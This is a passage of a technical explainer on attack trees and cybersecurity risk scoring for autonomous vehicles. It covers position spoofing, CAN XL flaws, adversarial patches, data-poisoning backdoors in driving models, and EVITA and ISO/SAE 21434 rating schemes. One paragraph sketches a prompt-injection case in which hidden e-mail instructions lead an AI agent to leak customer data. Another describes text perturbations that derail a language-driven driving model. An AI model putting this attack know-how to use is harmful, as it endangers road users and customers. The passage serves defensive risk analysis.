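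In the simulated test, the vehicle travelled at up to 6 metres per second and had to overtake a car that started 25 metres ahead and moved at 3 metres per second. The simulator supplied position and detection data directly, without simulating any sensors. Roberts and colleagues ran the scenario 300 times without an attack and 100 times with each of nine attacks. Six attacks shifted the reported position sideways or lengthways during the manoeuvre, and three delayed the position messages.

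| Attack | Success | Collision | Emergency braking in the passing lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 4.6% | 19% |
| Sideways shift, 20–25 cm | 24% | 24% | 34% |
| Sideways shift, medium | 2% | 5% | 81% |
| Sideways shift, about 1 m | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Lengthways shift, small | 24% | 23% | 30% |
| Lengthways shift, medium | 5% | 58% | 25% |
| Lengthways shift, about 1 m | 0% | 34% | 51% |
| Delay of 0.3 s | 51% | 20% | 16% |
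| Delay of 0.6 s | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| Delay of 1.0 s | 29% | 41% | 14% |

A larger shift did not always cause more collisions. With the medium sideways shift, the vehicle usually braked and got stuck in the passing lane, and the collision rate was about the same as without an attack. The leaf's value therefore depends on the root. The 1-metre shifts are the most effective attacks if the root is "the vehicle fails to complete the manoeuvre", while the medium lengthways shift is the most effective if the root is "the vehicle collides". Roberts and colleagues consider small shifts the most promising for an attacker, because a 1-metre shift is probably large enough to notice.

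The paper describes the effect of the shorter delays as minimal, which is true of the success rate but not of collisions. With a delay of only 0.3 seconds, collisions rose from 4.6% to 20%. At 6 metres per second, the vehicle travels 1.8 metres in that time.

Nearly half of the baseline runs failed without any attack, which the team attributes to an algorithm still in development. The published baseline outcomes also add up to only about 90%, whereas those for each attack add up to 100%. An analyst should therefore not use the 76% failure rate for the smallest sideways shift as the attack's chance of success. That shift reduced the share of successful runs from 51.6% to 24%. If the attack never makes a run succeed that would otherwise have failed, it causes (51.6 − 24) / 51.6 ≈ 53% of the runs that would have succeeded to fail.

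That figure also applies only if the attacker is already inside the vehicle's network, perhaps through a compromised software library or an insider. If we use the fictitious value of 0.05 for N from the braking tree, the probability of the whole attack would be 0.05 × 0.53 ≈ 0.03.

As a defence, Roberts and colleagues suggest running a second planner in parallel and treating any disagreement between the two as a possible attack. They say the second planner must be isolated from the main one. It would also need its own position data, because two planners that receive the same false position will probably choose the same bad path.

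In *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software*, Roberts (2025) simulated electromagnetic interference with the sensor that measures a vehicle's steering. Without an attack, the vehicle completed every overtaking run, and only 1% involved a safety violation. With the strongest interference, it failed to complete 33% of runs and collided in 7%. Localisation lost the vehicle's position in 28% of runs, and planning then switched repeatedly between tracks. The weakest interference had no effect on safety when the vehicle drove straight ahead, but it caused collisions in 3% of overtaking runs.

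Errors can travel down from perception to control, and also up from the steering system to localisation and planning. An attack tree that puts the steering sensor only under "control" would miss the upward route.

### Hostile driving

A hostile driver needs a car but no access to the victim's sensors, software or network. In the braking example, suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second, two seconds (40 metres) behind another car. If that car blocks the view of the broken-down car and changes lane at the last moment, the vehicle still has about 40 metres and needs only 25 to stop. But if a hostile driver has just cut in 15 metres ahead, the broken-down car may come into view too late, even though perception, localisation and the brakes have all worked correctly. Planning can defend against this by quickly restoring a safe gap.

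*A Benchmark for Security Evaluation of Adversarial Manoeuvre Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Emamy, Maugeri and colleagues, 2026) describes training a simulated attacker that could use only physically possible driving manoeuvres and had no information about the victim's software. On a simulated highway, the attacker raised the victim's rate of mission failure by 10 percentage points. These results are preliminary, and a failed mission is not necessarily a crash. Careless drivers also cut in front of other vehicles, so a cut-in may already appear in the manufacturer's fault tree. The attack tree needs a separate value for this event because an attacker can choose the worst moment and try again.

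### How much research covers these routes?

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks on learned models that caused a whole vehicle or driving system to fail. It covers 21 papers, selected from 9,748 search results and by following up references. Thirteen describe attacks on perception, seven on end-to-end models and one on prediction and planning. None describes an attack on a learned model for localisation or control.

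The one planning attack combines data tampering and hostile driving. The attacker first plants malicious examples in the training data of a model that controls a car in congested traffic. Later, the attacker drives near the car at a particular combination of speed and position, which makes the model accelerate or brake wrongly. An attack tree represents these two steps as an ordered AND node.

The low count means that an analyst has few results to draw on for a vehicle with learned planning. It omits some attacks on localisation and planning because Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues left out those that did not target a learned model, including attacks on the rule-based OpenPlanner and most satellite spoofing. They also left out studies that never ran the whole system, and their search ended in January 2024.

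### When the vehicle has no separate stages

End-to-end systems, which came second in that count, may have no list of objects to falsify and no separate planner to mislead. An analyst can divide the attacker's goal by the system's inputs instead:

- The end-to-end system does not brake in time (OR)
  - Alter what its cameras record
  - Alter its text instructions (AND)
    - Gain access to the text
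    - Change it in a way that affects the path
  - Drive another vehicle in a way that misleads it
  - Tamper with the model or its training data

This tree has fewer intermediate steps, so it gives less guidance on where a check inside the software might stop an attack. The leaves also need values from driving tests of the complete system. *AD²* points out that each output of such a system affects its next inputs, so errors can build up during an attack. A test on recorded images would not show this build-up.

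Such tests are becoming more common. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) reports that hostile traffic noticeably lowered the simulated driving scores of two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked the text input of two versions of Alpamayo, an NVIDIA driving model that takes camera images and text and produces written reasoning and a path. They changed capitalisation, scrambled words or added stray characters without altering the meaning of the text.

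In simulations where the model's decisions affected what it saw next, these changes pushed the vehicle significantly further from its reference path in 72% of cases for the older version and 48% for the newer one. Collision rates also rose. The team assumed that the attacker could alter the digital text and did not show how to do so through a microphone or other device. Simple software that cleaned up the text substantially reduced the success rates, but it would not stop an attack through the cameras.

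A model's written reasoning is not a reliable replacement for the missing stages, because Teymoorianfard and colleagues found only a weak link between the reasoning and the path. Corrupted text sometimes changed the reasoning without much effect on the path, and sometimes changed the path a lot while the reasoning stayed almost the same. Wrong reasoning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for wrong driving, which makes "the model reasons that the road is clear" a weak intermediate node below "the vehicle does not brake". Attacks that lengthen the reasoning belong with other delays, because the model takes longer when it writes more.

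### Altered commands on the internal network

For decades, many vehicles have used a network called CAN to connect the computers that run their brakes, steering and other systems. *Modelling Safety of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs) under Cyber-Attacks* (Kosari, Popov and Roy, 2023) summarises its known weaknesses. Every computer on the network can read every message, and nothing proves who sent it. An attacker can therefore insert false commands, or send so many high-priority messages that other computers cannot transmit.

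Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven new flaws in CAN XL, the latest version of the CAN standard. CAN XL's basic rules for sending messages and handling errors also retain every known weakness of the older versions. The researchers confirmed the flaws in commercial hardware and demonstrated attacks on a test bench that imitates a vehicle's network. An attacker could intercept and replace messages, disconnect a chosen computer or send different information to different systems. Several attacks were faster and harder to detect than similar attacks on classic CAN.

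These results support leaf B, suppressing the brake command, but not leaf N. The attacker must already control one computer on the network, and the study doesn't show how to gain that control. The analyst should check which version of CAN a vehicle uses, because few production vehicles have CAN XL yet. Georgia Tech researchers have proposed changes to the standard that would prevent several of the attacks, and recommend adding message authentication and systems that detect unusual activity.

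### When the attacker reaches the safety monitor

Some vehicles have an independent safety monitor, a device that checks what the driving software is doing and can, for example, bring the vehicle to a safe stop. In these vehicles, the root of the braking tree becomes an AND node, because an attack succeeds only if the driving software fails to brake and the monitor fails to step in.

Kosari and colleagues modelled what happens if an attacker interferes with perception or with the monitor. Their model moves at random between a clear road, various kinds of hazard and an accident. Without attacks, the probability of an accident within 100 hours of driving was about 0.4%. They then worsened one part of the system at a time. Making perception overlook ten times as many hazards had almost no effect, but making the monitor ten times as likely to fail after perception had correctly detected a hazard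 raised the probability to 14%. With all five kinds of interference they studied, it exceeded 90%.

The ranking is more useful than the numbers, because Kosari and colleagues assumed the frequency and success rate of attacks without data. Also, a tenfold increase in one failure rate should raise the probability of an accident at most about tenfold, to around 4%, so the 14% is hard to explain. Still, their warning about combined attacks is sound. Safety engineers often analyse one failure at a time because accidental failures rarely coincide, but an attacker can cause several at once.

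The braking tree shows how much this matters. An attacker who tries everything had a 0.209 chance of preventing the vehicle from braking. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of these failures. The chance falls to 0.209 × 0.01 ≈ 0.002. Now suppose that anyone who enters the internal network can also switch off the monitor:

- The attacker gets in, and the vehicle does not brake: 0.05 × 0.917 ≈ 0.046
- The attacker stays outside, the vehicle does not brake, and the monitor also fails: 0.95 × 0.172 × 0.01 ≈ 0.002
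- Total: about 0.047

The total is more than twenty times as high as with a monitor that the attacker cannot reach. Putting the monitor on the same network also changes the ranking of defences. Blocking N was the least useful of the defences compared when there was no monitor, but here it cuts the total from 0.047 to about 0.002. Blocking any other single leaf leaves the total above 0.04.

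## How does a tree represent an attack on a neural network?

To test an attack on a neural network, researchers usually alter a set of images and measure the share that the model gets wrong. In an attack tree, this error rate can serve as a leaf's chance of success only if the leaf covers just what happens once an altered image has reached the model. Before that, the attacker has to learn enough about the model to design the alteration and then put it in front of the camera. If an attacker has a 5% chance of getting that far, and 90% of altered images fool the model, the attack's chance of success is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045.

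An attack also needs someone who wants to carry it out. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects intruders in computer networks, cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever evaded detection using a model's gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks often described as "real-world", some of which academics carried out without malice. It is unclear who else would want to carry those out. The braking tree doesn't cover motive, because its values are for an attacker who has already decided to try.

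### What the attacker knows about the model

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its internal parameters, and can use the gradients to work out which changes to an image would mislead it most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs, called queries, and observe the outputs. Some black-box methods change an image slightly and use the model's output to choose the next change. In others, the attacker trains a similar model, called a proxy, and attacks it with white-box methods, because images that fool the proxy often fool the real model too.

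Suppose an attacker wants to hide the broken-down car from the camera (H1) with a printed patch. With fictitious values, two of the routes might look like this:

| Route | Prepare | Model misses the car | Put the patch on the car | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Obtain the model: 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.162 |
| Proxy | Collect images and train a proxy: 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.405 |

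The white-box patch has the higher error rate, but an attacker who does not yet have the model is more likely to succeed with a proxy. If anyone can download the model, as may be true of open-source driving software, the chance of obtaining it rises from 0.2 to 1 and the white-box route's chance of success rises to 0.81. The same laboratory result can therefore lead to very different leaf values for two vehicles.

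### Separate leaves for the model and the delivery

Yamaguchi and Aoki (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, extended attack trees to keep measured error rates apart from ordinary probabilities. The analyst first lists the known methods for making adversarial examples and records four attributes of each:

- whether the alteration is physical or digital
- whether the attacker makes it for one particular input or for many
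- whether the method calculates it in one step or improves it repeatedly
- how much the attacker knows about the model

The analyst then writes scenarios. A scenario combines one or more methods with the ordinary steps needed to deliver the result, and the methods must have the same attributes as the scenario. An attacker who puts stickers on a stop sign can prepare them in advance, so a slow method is enough. A digital attack would have to alter images between the camera and the model while the vehicle is driving, which requires a fast method.

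Each scenario becomes a branch of the tree, and branches that begin with the same attributes are merged. The branch for the sticker attack is:

- The model misreads a stop sign
  - Physical
    - Made for one particular sign
      - Improved repeatedly
        - White-box
          - Sticker attack (AND)
            - Make an adversarial example (OR)
              - Use RP2, a method for designing physical alterations
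            - Deliver it (AND)
              - Get information about the model
              - Put the stickers on the sign

Two values are then calculated from the bottom up:

| Node | Attack probability | Minimum number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Method | error rate × frequency | queries the method needs |
| List of methods (OR) | highest | lowest |
| Ordinary step | assigned probability | queries the step needs |
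| List of ordinary steps (AND) | product | sum |
| Scenario (AND) | best method × all the steps | sum of the two lists |
| Attributes and root | weighted sum | lowest |

A method's "frequency" is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how easy it is to use. In their experiments, Yamaguchi and Aoki gave 0.9 to methods from a ready-made software library and 0.7 to the others. The weights near the top of the tree represent how often attackers choose each branch. The query count excludes white-box branches, which need no queries.

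Multiplying each method's error rate by its frequency before choosing the best method can lead to the wrong choice. A library method with an error rate of 0.75 and a frequency of 0.9 scores 0.675, while a method that the attacker has to program, with an error rate of 0.95 and a frequency of 0.7, scores 0.665. The weaker method ranks first, although an attacker who can program would presumably use the stronger one.

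### One scenario by hand

Yamaguchi and Aoki illustrate their formulas with a small tree that has one scenario for each level of knowledge. In the query scenario, the attacker can use Boundary Attack, with an error rate of 0.4 and 1,300 queries, or SimBA, with an error rate of 0.5 and 700 queries. Both attacks have a frequency of 0.9. The only ordinary step, getting access to the model, has a probability of 0.05 and needs no queries.

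- Best method: max(0.4 × 0.9, 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.45
- Attack probability of the scenario: 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225
- Minimum number of queries: min(1,300, 700) + 0 = 700

In the proxy scenario, the best method scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is higher than in the query scenario. But the attacker must also complete three ordinary steps, one of which takes 500 queries. These steps have a combined probability of 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.0004, so the attack probability is 0.54 × 0.0004 = 0.000216. The figure gives 0.0072 for the white-box scenario.

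The root is the weighted sum of the three:

| Scenario | Attack probability | Weight | Contribution to the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 0.0072 | 0.1 | 0.00072 |
| Proxy | 0.000216 | 0.3 | 0.00006 |
| Query | 0.0225 | 0.6 | 0.01350 |
| Root | | | 0.0143 |

The paper prints 0.00109 at the root, which does not follow from its formula. Reordering the three weights does not explain the difference, because the lowest possible result is 0.0045. The printed minimum of 500 queries is correct. This tree is only an illustration, so the mistake does not show that the experimental results are wrong. Yamaguchi and Aoki have published their code, and anyone who wants to rely on those results should rerun it.

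### Three image classifiers

The experiments covered three classifiers: one for road signs, one that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays and one for items of clothing.

| | Road signs | Chest X-rays | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Nodes in the tree | 68 | 77 | 58 |
| Attack probability | 5.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.58 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.05 × 10⁻³ |
| Minimum number of queries | 215 | 10 | 50 |

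The error rates come from tests on only 50 images. If a method fools the model on 25 of them, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 37% and 63%.

The assumed probabilities affect the result much more than the error rate does. Yamaguchi and Aoki gave each ordinary step a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, so the product of two such steps can vary a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, whereas raising an error rate from 0.4 to 0.8 only doubles the result. They suggest taking the probabilities of ordinary steps from past data such as annual crime reports, but few such records are likely to exist for stickers on road signs. The 5.39 × 10⁻⁵ is therefore not an estimate of how often someone will fool a vehicle. Nor is it good evidence that the road-sign model is safer than the clothing model, because some of the weights differ between the trees.

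An analyst could at least make such judgements easier to check by recording the evidence behind them. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes four levels for research on AI security, from theory with no particular application to a weakness that someone has exploited in practice.

### Why adversarial training raised the attack probability

Comparing versions of the same tree is safer, because most of the assumptions stay the same. Yamaguchi and Aoki did this for the clothing classifier:

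| Defence | Attack probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1.05 × 10⁻³ |
| Adversarial training | 1.58 × 10⁻³ |
| Making a proxy harder to train | 1.04 × 10⁻³ |
| Making query access harder to get | 5.38 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Query limit | 2.79 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Adversarial training and query limit | 1.31 × 10⁻⁵ |

Adversarial training trains a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to classify them correctly. In this case, it stopped the white-box attacks and cut the error rate of most proxy attacks to zero. But one query method, which belonged to the easiest scenario, fooled the retrained model more often than the original. The small tree above shows how this can raise the root value. Removing the white-box and proxy scenarios entirely would lower the root value only from 0.0143 to 0.0135. If SimBA's error rate then rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the root value would be about 0.020.

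The query limit worked for the same reason. In the tree, an attacker who trains a proxy needed at least 50 queries, and every query method needed more than that. Yamaguchi and Aoki assumed that the system would block any account that exceeded 50, so they set the probability of those methods to zero. This removed about 97% of the attack probability. Adversarial training then roughly halved what was left, so it was useful once the limit had blocked the easiest attack.

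A query limit would be much less useful for a vehicle than for an online service. The service can block an account, but a car's owner can show its camera as many images as they like. At ten images a second, the 215 queries in the road-sign tree would take about 22 seconds. However, the attacker would also have to read the model's output, including its confidence in each answer, which SimBA needs and a vehicle may not reveal. A vehicle's attack tree should therefore have a separate leaf for "read the model's output", which the manufacturer can defend against.

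Adversarial training also has mixed effects in driving models. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained a stop-sign detector on examples made with RP2 and tested it with FGSM, a simple one-step method. After retraining, the detector's accuracy score under FGSM fell from 72.65% to 40.78%. Training on examples from another method, Auto-PGD, raised it to 85.60%.

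They also retrained the OpenPilot model that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, using a mixture of attacks. Within 20 metres, the average error under the Auto-PGD attack fell from 34.45 to 5.84 metres. But at 60 to 80 metres, when the images contained random noise, the retrained model placed the vehicle about 43 metres too close on average, compared with an error of 0.14 metres before retraining. In the braking example, this defence might stop the vehicle from braking too late but make it brake for no reason. An analyst who recalculates only the braking tree would miss the risk of unnecessary braking.

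### The average attacker and the best attacker

The weighted sum at the root is an average over attackers, of whom 10% choose the white-box scenario, 30% the proxy and 60% the queries. An attacker who knows which scenario is best would choose it, and in the small tree that attacker's probability of success is 0.0225 instead of 0.0143. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), the vehicle security standard ISO/SAE 21434 also takes the highest value in its example of combining several attack paths.

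The difference grows when the manufacturer adds a defence. If it blocks the query scenario completely and the weights stay the same, the root's probability falls to about 0.0008, because keeping the weights fixed implies that the 60% of attackers who would have used queries give up. If they switch to the white-box scenario instead, their probability is 0.0072, about nine times as high. A weighted sum with fixed weights therefore exaggerates the benefit of blocking a popular route. An analyst can avoid this by taking the maximum or by choosing new weights for each defence.

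Yamaguchi and Aoki also tested the road-sign classifier without a vehicle, so their result can support a leaf about single images but not one about a vehicle's whole approach to a sign.

### Later methods

Methods published since 2023 also separate how hard an attack is from how well it works, but they were not designed for vehicles. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) replaces the tree with a questionnaire that asks the system's owner about a particular attacker, such as how easily that person could alter the training data or the model's inputs. It multiplies the answers to get a feasibility score, rescales that score, and multiplies it by success rates from published research on similar systems. Physical and digital attacks get separate rates, which is sensible because digital attacks had higher success rates in every field the team examined.

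Experts rated FRAME's accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average across six real systems, none of them a vehicle. They also suggested a question about how many queries an attack needs, since a monitoring system may notice an attack that needs many. FRAME's likelihoods are useful for ranking attacks but should not be used as probabilities in a tree, because the rescaling sets the most feasible attack to 1 and the least feasible to 0, however hard they are.

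FRAME also handles adversarial training poorly. If an attack has a score of 6.0 and succeeds 30% of the time after retraining, the new score is 6.0 × 0.3 = 1.8. But the original score already includes a success rate, so the calculation counts success twice. Multiplying by a success rate also can't raise a score, so FRAME could not have reproduced the increase that Yamaguchi and Aoki found.

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) applies attack trees to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as e-mail. Each way of attacking the agent gets two ratings, one for whether the attacker has the skill and one for the chance of success against the existing defences. A lookup table combines the two into a single rating of low, moderate or high. The method then takes the highest rating among alternatives and the lowest among objectives that the attacker must achieve together.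 Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths interact. It can also overestimate the risk of a long chain of steps. Five independent steps with a 0.5 chance each have a combined chance of about 0.03, but taking the lowest gives 0.5.

In one example, a customer sends an e-mail with hidden instructions to make an agent leak other customers' data. The attacker has to both manipulate the agent and get the data out. Manipulating the agent stayed rated "high" throughout, because the agent has to read customers' e-mails. Restricting whom the agent could write to and cleaning up its replies cut the risk score from 9 to 3. The same reasoning applies to the braking tree. If the manufacturer can't make the camera model reliable against patches, it can still protect the lidar, since the attacker needs to defeat both.

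Other researchers have used attack graphs. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) extends MulVAL, a program that generates these graphs, to systems that contain machine learning. *ATAG* (2025) also builds on MulVAL, for applications with AI agents.

### Attacks on the training data

Yamaguchi and Aoki mention data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data used to train a model, but do not analyse it. A poisoned model may have a backdoor, which means that it behaves normally until it encounters a particular trigger. In the braking example, this would be another way to achieve H1:

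- The camera model misses the car because of a backdoor (AND, in this order)
  - Get altered examples into the training data (OR)
    - Add them to a public dataset
    - Alter data on its way to the manufacturer
  - The manufacturer trains the model on them, and its tests do not reveal the backdoor
  - Put the trigger where the camera will see it

Lazrag, Hammi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks*, study the first route for public lidar datasets. Gupta and Passerone describe the second, in which the attacker intercepts data during collection. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) attacks models that label every pixel of a road scene. The attacker needs only general knowledge of the model's task and control over part of the training data, with no access to the model itself. The trigger can be a printed sticker.

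The middle step is unusual because the manufacturer carries it out. Good results on ordinary accuracy tests are not evidence that this step will fail, because *BadNets* (2017), an early study of backdoors, found that a model with a backdoor performs as well on the developer's test data as a clean one. To give this leaf a low value, the analyst needs evidence of checks on the data itself or of tests designed to find triggers.

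A backdoor can also affect planning. *BadDreamer* (2026) targets a world model, which predicts how the scene around the vehicle will develop. The attacker poisons a small fraction of the video used to adapt the model for driving. When the trigger appears, the model predicts a clear road, so the planner, which chooses the path, no longer steers around an obstacle. The attacker doesn't have to alter the planner or its training labels. In a vehicle that plans this way, the backdoor alone might be enough to reach the root of the braking tree, whereas a backdoor in the camera model leaves the lidar working.

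The analyst can't set the values of the leaves in this branch independently. More poisoned data usually makes a backdoor more reliable, but *Mithridates* (2023) notes that moderation on the platforms that supply data makes it difficult or expensive to compromise a large share. In a fictitious example, an attacker has a 0.05 chance of poisoning 0.1% of the data, which gives a trigger that works 40% of the time, and a 0.005 chance of poisoning 5%, which gives a trigger that works 95% of the time. The smaller attack is more likely to succeed, with a probability of 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, compared with 0.005 × 0.95 ≈ 0.005 for the larger one. An analyst who combined the higher value from each would get 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.048, the probability of an attack that nobody can carry out. *RMF* (2024) proposes measuring the damage from a backdoor together with the attacker's effort, which could help an analyst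 find realistic pairs of values.

Poisoning also links vehicles that an attack tree would normally model separately. Suppose a backdoor has a 0.01 chance of getting into the model, and a trigger then works on 60% of vehicles. The chance of success against one vehicle is 0.006. If an attacker tries ten vehicles with the same software, the chance that at least one attack succeeds would be 0.058 if the vehicles were independent. The correct figure is about 0.01, because either all ten have the backdoor or none does. The average number of successes is 0.06 in both cases, but when the vehicles share a backdoor, about six of the ten attacks succeed together.

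*Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) scores poisoning the model that makes driving decisions at 3.8 and impersonating a sensor at 3. Three quarters of the difference comes from the number of people affected. A tree for a single vehicle has no place for that number, so the analyst has to record it separately or draw a second tree whose root concerns the whole fleet.

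## How does a tree become a risk score?

To help a manufacturer decide which attacks in a finished attack tree to deal with first, an analyst rates how easily someone could carry out each attack (attack feasibility) and how much harm it would do (impact), then combines the two ratings into a risk score. The earlier calculations for the braking tree used exact costs and probabilities. Manufacturers rarely have these figures for a new vehicle, so most vehicle security methods use coarse ratings such as "low" and "high".

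### How EVITA scored attacks

The EVITA project published a complete scoring method in 2009. Analysts estimate the effort each asset attack takes and convert it into an "attack probability" from 1 (hardest) to 5 (easiest). This number only ranks attacks and is not a mathematical probability. Ruddle and colleagues give an OR node the highest value below it. They give an AND node the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attack.

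In one attack from the tree for unauthorised braking, the attacker sends a false brake warning by radio, which is rated 5, and forges satellite signals, which is rated 4. The attack needs both steps, so it takes the lower rating, 4.

Severity has a separate rating from 0 to 4 for each of safety, privacy, money and the vehicle's operation. A safety severity of 3 means life-threatening or fatal injuries in one vehicle, and 4 means the same in several. Safety risks also get a rating for controllability, which is how far the driver can still prevent the accident. This rating runs from C1, where a normal human response is usually enough, to C4, where no human response can help.

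A chart then gives the risk level for each of the 80 combinations. The whole chart follows one formula:

risk level = severity + attack probability + controllability − 4

Negative results count as 0, and anything above 7 becomes "R7+", a risk level unlikely to be acceptable. For the false brake warning, severity is 4 and controllability is C3, so the risk level is 4 + 4 + 3 − 4 = 7.

Controllability strongly affects the risk scores of self-driving vehicles. Ruddle and colleagues assumed that the driver would brake manually, so they rated the loss of active braking at most R4, a moderate commercial risk. If nobody is watching the road, a failure to brake could kill someone (severity 3) and no human response can help (C4). For the easiest attacks, the result is 3 + 5 + 4 − 4 = 8, or R7+, even though the attacks are no easier to carry out.

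### From a research project to a legal requirement

In 2016, the engineering association SAE published J3061, a guidebook on vehicle cybersecurity. ISO/SAE 21434, which replaced it in August 2021, sets out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA).

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to assess and mitigate cybersecurity risks to obtain type approval, which they need before they can sell a vehicle model. Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (2021), in *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0*, expected 54 countries to adopt the regulation into national law within one to three years. The regulation also applies to autonomous vehicles, and the industry sees ISO/SAE 21434 as a way to comply with it. According to *PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023), only vehicle manufacturers need the approval, but they have to pass the security requirements on to every supplier.

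The steps and point values below come from the 2021 edition of the standard. Before using them, an analyst should check whether the standard or the regulation has since changed.

### The steps of a TARA

The analyst first defines the item under study, including its boundary, functions and preliminary design. The TARA then runs as follows, with the braking tree as an example:

| Step | In the braking example |
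|---|---|
| Asset: something worth protecting | Perception's list of objects |
| Damage scenario: the harm that could result | The vehicle hits the stationary car |
| Threat scenario: what could happen to the asset | Someone makes the car disappear from the list |
| Attack path: how an attacker could do this | {H1, H2} |
| Feasibility: high, medium, low or very low | Depends on the attacker's effort |
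| Impact: severe, major, moderate or negligible | Severe |
| Risk value: 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) | Depends on feasibility and impact |
| Treatment: avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk | Reduce it, for example with a better lidar |

Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) point out in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* that the standard sets out what to do but not how. An attack tree is one way to find the attack paths, and another is to start from known weaknesses and work upwards. *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* updates HEAVENS, an older vehicle method, to fit the standard, and recommends attack trees. The damage scenario becomes the root, with the threat scenarios directly below it.

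Lautenbach and colleagues then treat every route from a leaf to the root as an attack path. This works in their example, a truck's speed limiter, where a single leaf identifies each of the five attacks, but it fails for trees with AND nodes. In the braking tree, H1 would become a path of its own, although it achieves nothing without H2. The standard suggests rating a threat scenario by its most feasible path, so a step that is easy but useless on its own could determine the rating. An analyst can avoid this by using the tree's minimal attacks as the attack paths.

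### Points for effort

The standard recommends three ways to rate feasibility. The most detailed is attack potential, which measures the effort an attack requires. The analyst gives points for five factors and adds them up. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, list the standard's values:

| Factor | Points |
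|---|---|
| Time | up to 1 week: 0; up to 1 month: 1; up to 6 months: 4; up to 3 years: 10; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; several kinds of bespoke: 9 |

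| Total points | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|
| 0–13 | High |
| 14–19 | Medium |
| 20–24 | Low |
| 25 or more | Very low |

EVITA used the same points for every factor except time. There, an attack that took up to three months scored 10 points and one that took up to six months scored 17, whereas the standard gives both 4. The labels also run in opposite directions, because "high" means a lot of effort in EVITA and an easy attack in the standard. Three of EVITA's attacks look much easier with the standard's time points:

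| Attack | EVITA's points and attack probability | Points and feasibility in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Forge satellite signals | 11 (4 out of 5) | 8 (high) |
| Spoof a sensor in the vehicle | 24 (2 out of 5) | 18 (medium) |
| Send false messages on the internal network | 23 (2 out of 5) | 17 (medium) |

An analyst who reuses EVITA's ratings therefore has to recalculate them. The ratings also describe vehicles from 2009, before manufacturers added security measures to in-vehicle networks.

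### Adding up the steps or rating the whole attack

An attack with several steps can get different ratings depending on how the analyst combines the steps. The following points for the braking tree are fictitious. H1 and P take three weeks each, and H2 and N take four months each. "Whole attack" means that the analyst asks each of the five questions once, about everything the attacker has to do.

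| | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: hide the car from the camera | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High |
| H2: hide the car from the lidar | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 18 | Medium |
| {H1, H2}, whole attack | 4 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 20 | Low |
| N: enter the internal network | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 21 | Low |
| P: shift the reported position | 1 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 14 | Medium |
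| {N, P}, whole attack | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 25 | Very low |

Hiding the car from both sensors takes less than six months in total, so time scores 4. The attacker needs one expert in cameras and another in lidar, which raises the expertise score from 6 to 8. Both steps use the same restricted knowledge and the same access to the broken-down car, so these each count only once.

If the analyst instead added the totals for H1 and H2, the result would be 11 + 18 = 29, or "very low", but this would count the same knowledge and access twice. EVITA's rule for AND nodes would give "medium", the rating of the harder step, because it ignores the difficulty of the easier one. The whole-attack rating falls between the two.

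Rating the whole attack best fits the definitions of the factors. EVITA's instructions also call for adding up the points for each path, but its published tables give each asset attack a separate rating and then use the lowest. This is quicker and lets analysts reuse ratings, but it doesn't account for the number of steps in an attack.

When a total is close to a threshold, changing one rating can change the result. If one expert understood both cameras and lidar, expertise would score 6 and {H1, H2} would fall from 20 points to 18, which is "medium". An analyst should therefore record the reason for each rating, so that others can see which judgement the result depends on.

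### Reading the risk from a matrix

The standard requires a risk value from 1 to 5 but leaves the formula or matrix to the analyst. Lautenbach and colleagues propose this matrix:

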